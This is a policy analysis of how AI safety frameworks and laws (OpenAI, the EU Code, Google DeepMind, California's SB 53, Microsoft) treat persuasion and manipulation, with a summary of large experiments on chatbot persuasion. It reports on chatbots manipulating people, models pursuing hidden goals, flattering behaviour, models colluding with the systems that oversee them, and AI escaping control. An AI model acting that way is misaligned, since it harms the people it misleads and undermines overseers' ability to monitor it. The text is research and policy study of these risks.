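California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not name persuasion. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if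 a person did it. Theft includes fraud, so an AI system that swindled people on its own could qualify if the losses were large enough, but a campaign that swung an election would not.

| List | Persuasion or manipulation | Threshold for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework, 2023 | Tracked | Yes |
| OpenAI's own framework, April 2025 | Removed | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | One of four named risks | Each signatory must set one |
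| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | Listed | Yes, exploratory |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Not named | None |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Listed | None yet |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Listed | None yet |

### How persuasive chatbots are

The largest experiments on the subject came out three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

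GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by an average of 10.5 points, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 11.8, in conversations that typically took about nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in the other. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation adds about 1.6 points. The newer version of GPT-4o beat an older one, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points, apparently because of differences in its later training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points,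 but it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

Extra training, or fine-tuning, also made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, raising its effect from roughly 6 points to 9. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had complained on X, Fortune reported, that the 2025 framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. These may be the models that most need testing for persuasion.

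Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) later compared chatbots with real campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, a chatbot's arguments raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert in an earlier study. These figures count people who changed sides or stopped being neutral, so they can't be compared with Hackenburg's, which measure movement on a scale. The chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer, since the video lasted a minute at most and a seven-turn conversation takes more time.

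The two studies disagree about whether telling a model to use facts and evidence makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used exactly the same instruction as Hackenburg's team but found no overall benefit, and GPT-4.1 became clearly less persuasive. Testers therefore cannot assume that the best technique for one model will bring out the full ability of another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation. Little doubt remains that chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments.

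### From changed opinions to serious harm

A changed survey answer does no harm by itself, so a threat model must also include people acting on their new opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which chatbots persuaded participants to sign real petitions and donate money to charity. But the size of the effect on opinions did not predict the size of the effect on actions. The strategy that changed opinions most changed behaviour less than any of the eight strategies designed to change behaviour. A developer that tested only opinions could therefore rank its models in the wrong order.

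Google DeepMind's own tests also measure behaviour. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, others talked to one with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a control group read equally one-sided cards. Afterwards, participants could commit real money to their choice.

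The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but results differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. It was least effective on health, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Akbulut's team also found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict whether it succeeded. Testing for persuasion therefore requires human participants, because software can count the tactics in a transcript but can't show whether they work. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they had to work with low stakes.

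The hardest step for a real campaign is getting people to talk to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many others would sit through a long political discussion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gets 1% of voters to have one conversation, that this raises its support among them by 10 points, and that 40% of the effect lasts until election day. Its share of the total vote rises by

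0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 percentage points.

To gain a whole point, it would have to reach a quarter of all voters.

An assistant that people already use does not have this problem. If half of all voters regularly asked a chatbot about politics and it moved them by one lasting point, the gain would be 0.5 points, over twelve times as much. Chen and colleagues worry that someone could gain control of systems that people trust for advice on elections. A better defence than testing how persuasive a model can be is to check regularly whether the model people actually use leans to one side, and who can change its instructions.

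A short warning may also offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people, that tested a warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may give one-sided information. The warning made people less susceptible to persuasion. People running a covert campaign will not display it, so schools, governments or the makers of popular chatbots would have to spread it.

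### Why the lists differ

The difficulty of measuring persuasion does not explain the disagreement very well. Persuasion tests are expensive, and their results don't directly show real harm, but the same is true of tests for help with biological weapons, a risk that OpenAI tracks. Google DeepMind has shown that a developer can run persuasion tests on a leading model.

OpenAI puts more weight on who should act, and its argument is good when applied to influence campaigns. These campaigns need many accounts and an audience, so a company can often catch them by watching how people use its products. But it can't monitor a persuasive model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Testing OpenAI's models before release wouldn't stop that person either, though it could warn everyone else how persuasive downloadable models will soon be.

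The definition of severity seems to matter most. Even if a perfect test existed and OpenAI accepted full responsibility for the risk, persuasion would struggle to qualify, because OpenAI's definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a stolen election need not involve any of them. If the definition included damage to democracy, persuasion might well pass the other criteria. An election result is hard to undo, and nobody in 2021 could hold millions of individual political conversations as cheaply as a chatbot can. The EU counts harm to society as a whole, so manipulation fits its list easily. Ziosi and colleagues observe more generally that the scope and criteria an organisation sets at the start determine which effects it pays attention to later.

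Better experiments alone will therefore not settle the matter, because they can show how likely a chatbot is to swing an election but not whether that belongs in the same category as thousands of deaths. A company can reasonably keep a short list of mass-casualty risks if somebody else is responsible for the other risks. In April 2025 it was far from clear that anyone was, since the EU's Code was still a draft.

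### What a fixed list gains and what it misses

With a fixed list, outsiders can compare companies and notice when one drops a risk. OpenAI's removal of persuasion was easy to criticise because persuasion had been on its list, and OpenAI had to explain the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review of twelve developers mentioned earlier, faults some companies for weakening commitments without a clear justification. OpenAI at least published a change log and a paragraph of reasons.

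Regulators also need something definite to enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. But according to the same review, it is unclear what would count as a violation, and the frameworks are full of phrases such as "as appropriate". When a document names a risk without setting a threshold, as Microsoft's and OpenAI's do with manipulation, a regulator has little to check. So far, the EU's list has done more to get companies to name manipulation in their documents than to get them to say what result would stop a release.

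The drawback is that a new risk can't be added until the list is revised. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. At the growth rate given earlier, the time horizon of leading models more than triples between versions. Manipulation was added 16 months after the first version. In 2025, neither of OpenAI's lists had a separate entry for agents that cooperate against instructions. The closest entry was undermining safeguards, where OpenAI mentions a model that colludes with the models overseeing it.

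A company can also wrongly assume that its list covers every safety risk. OpenAI dated its new framework 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped, because the old tests measured whether a model could change people's opinions, not whether it flattered them.

In addition to the four risks it names, the EU requires companies to search for others. Companies had done little of this on their own. Most of the twelve frameworks in the review scored close to zero for commitments to find unknown risks. Microsoft now says it looks for new risks through open-ended testing, horizon scanning and records of incidents. The duty to search is hard to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company looked but can't easily tell whether it looked in the right places.

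OpenAI's research categories could help here, since a company can add an entry before it has a finished test or a precise threshold. OpenAI promises to review the categories "periodically" and to share findings "where feasible", but it sets no deadline. If it set a date by which each entry must either get a threshold or come off the list with published reasons, outsiders could tell whether anyone was working on it.
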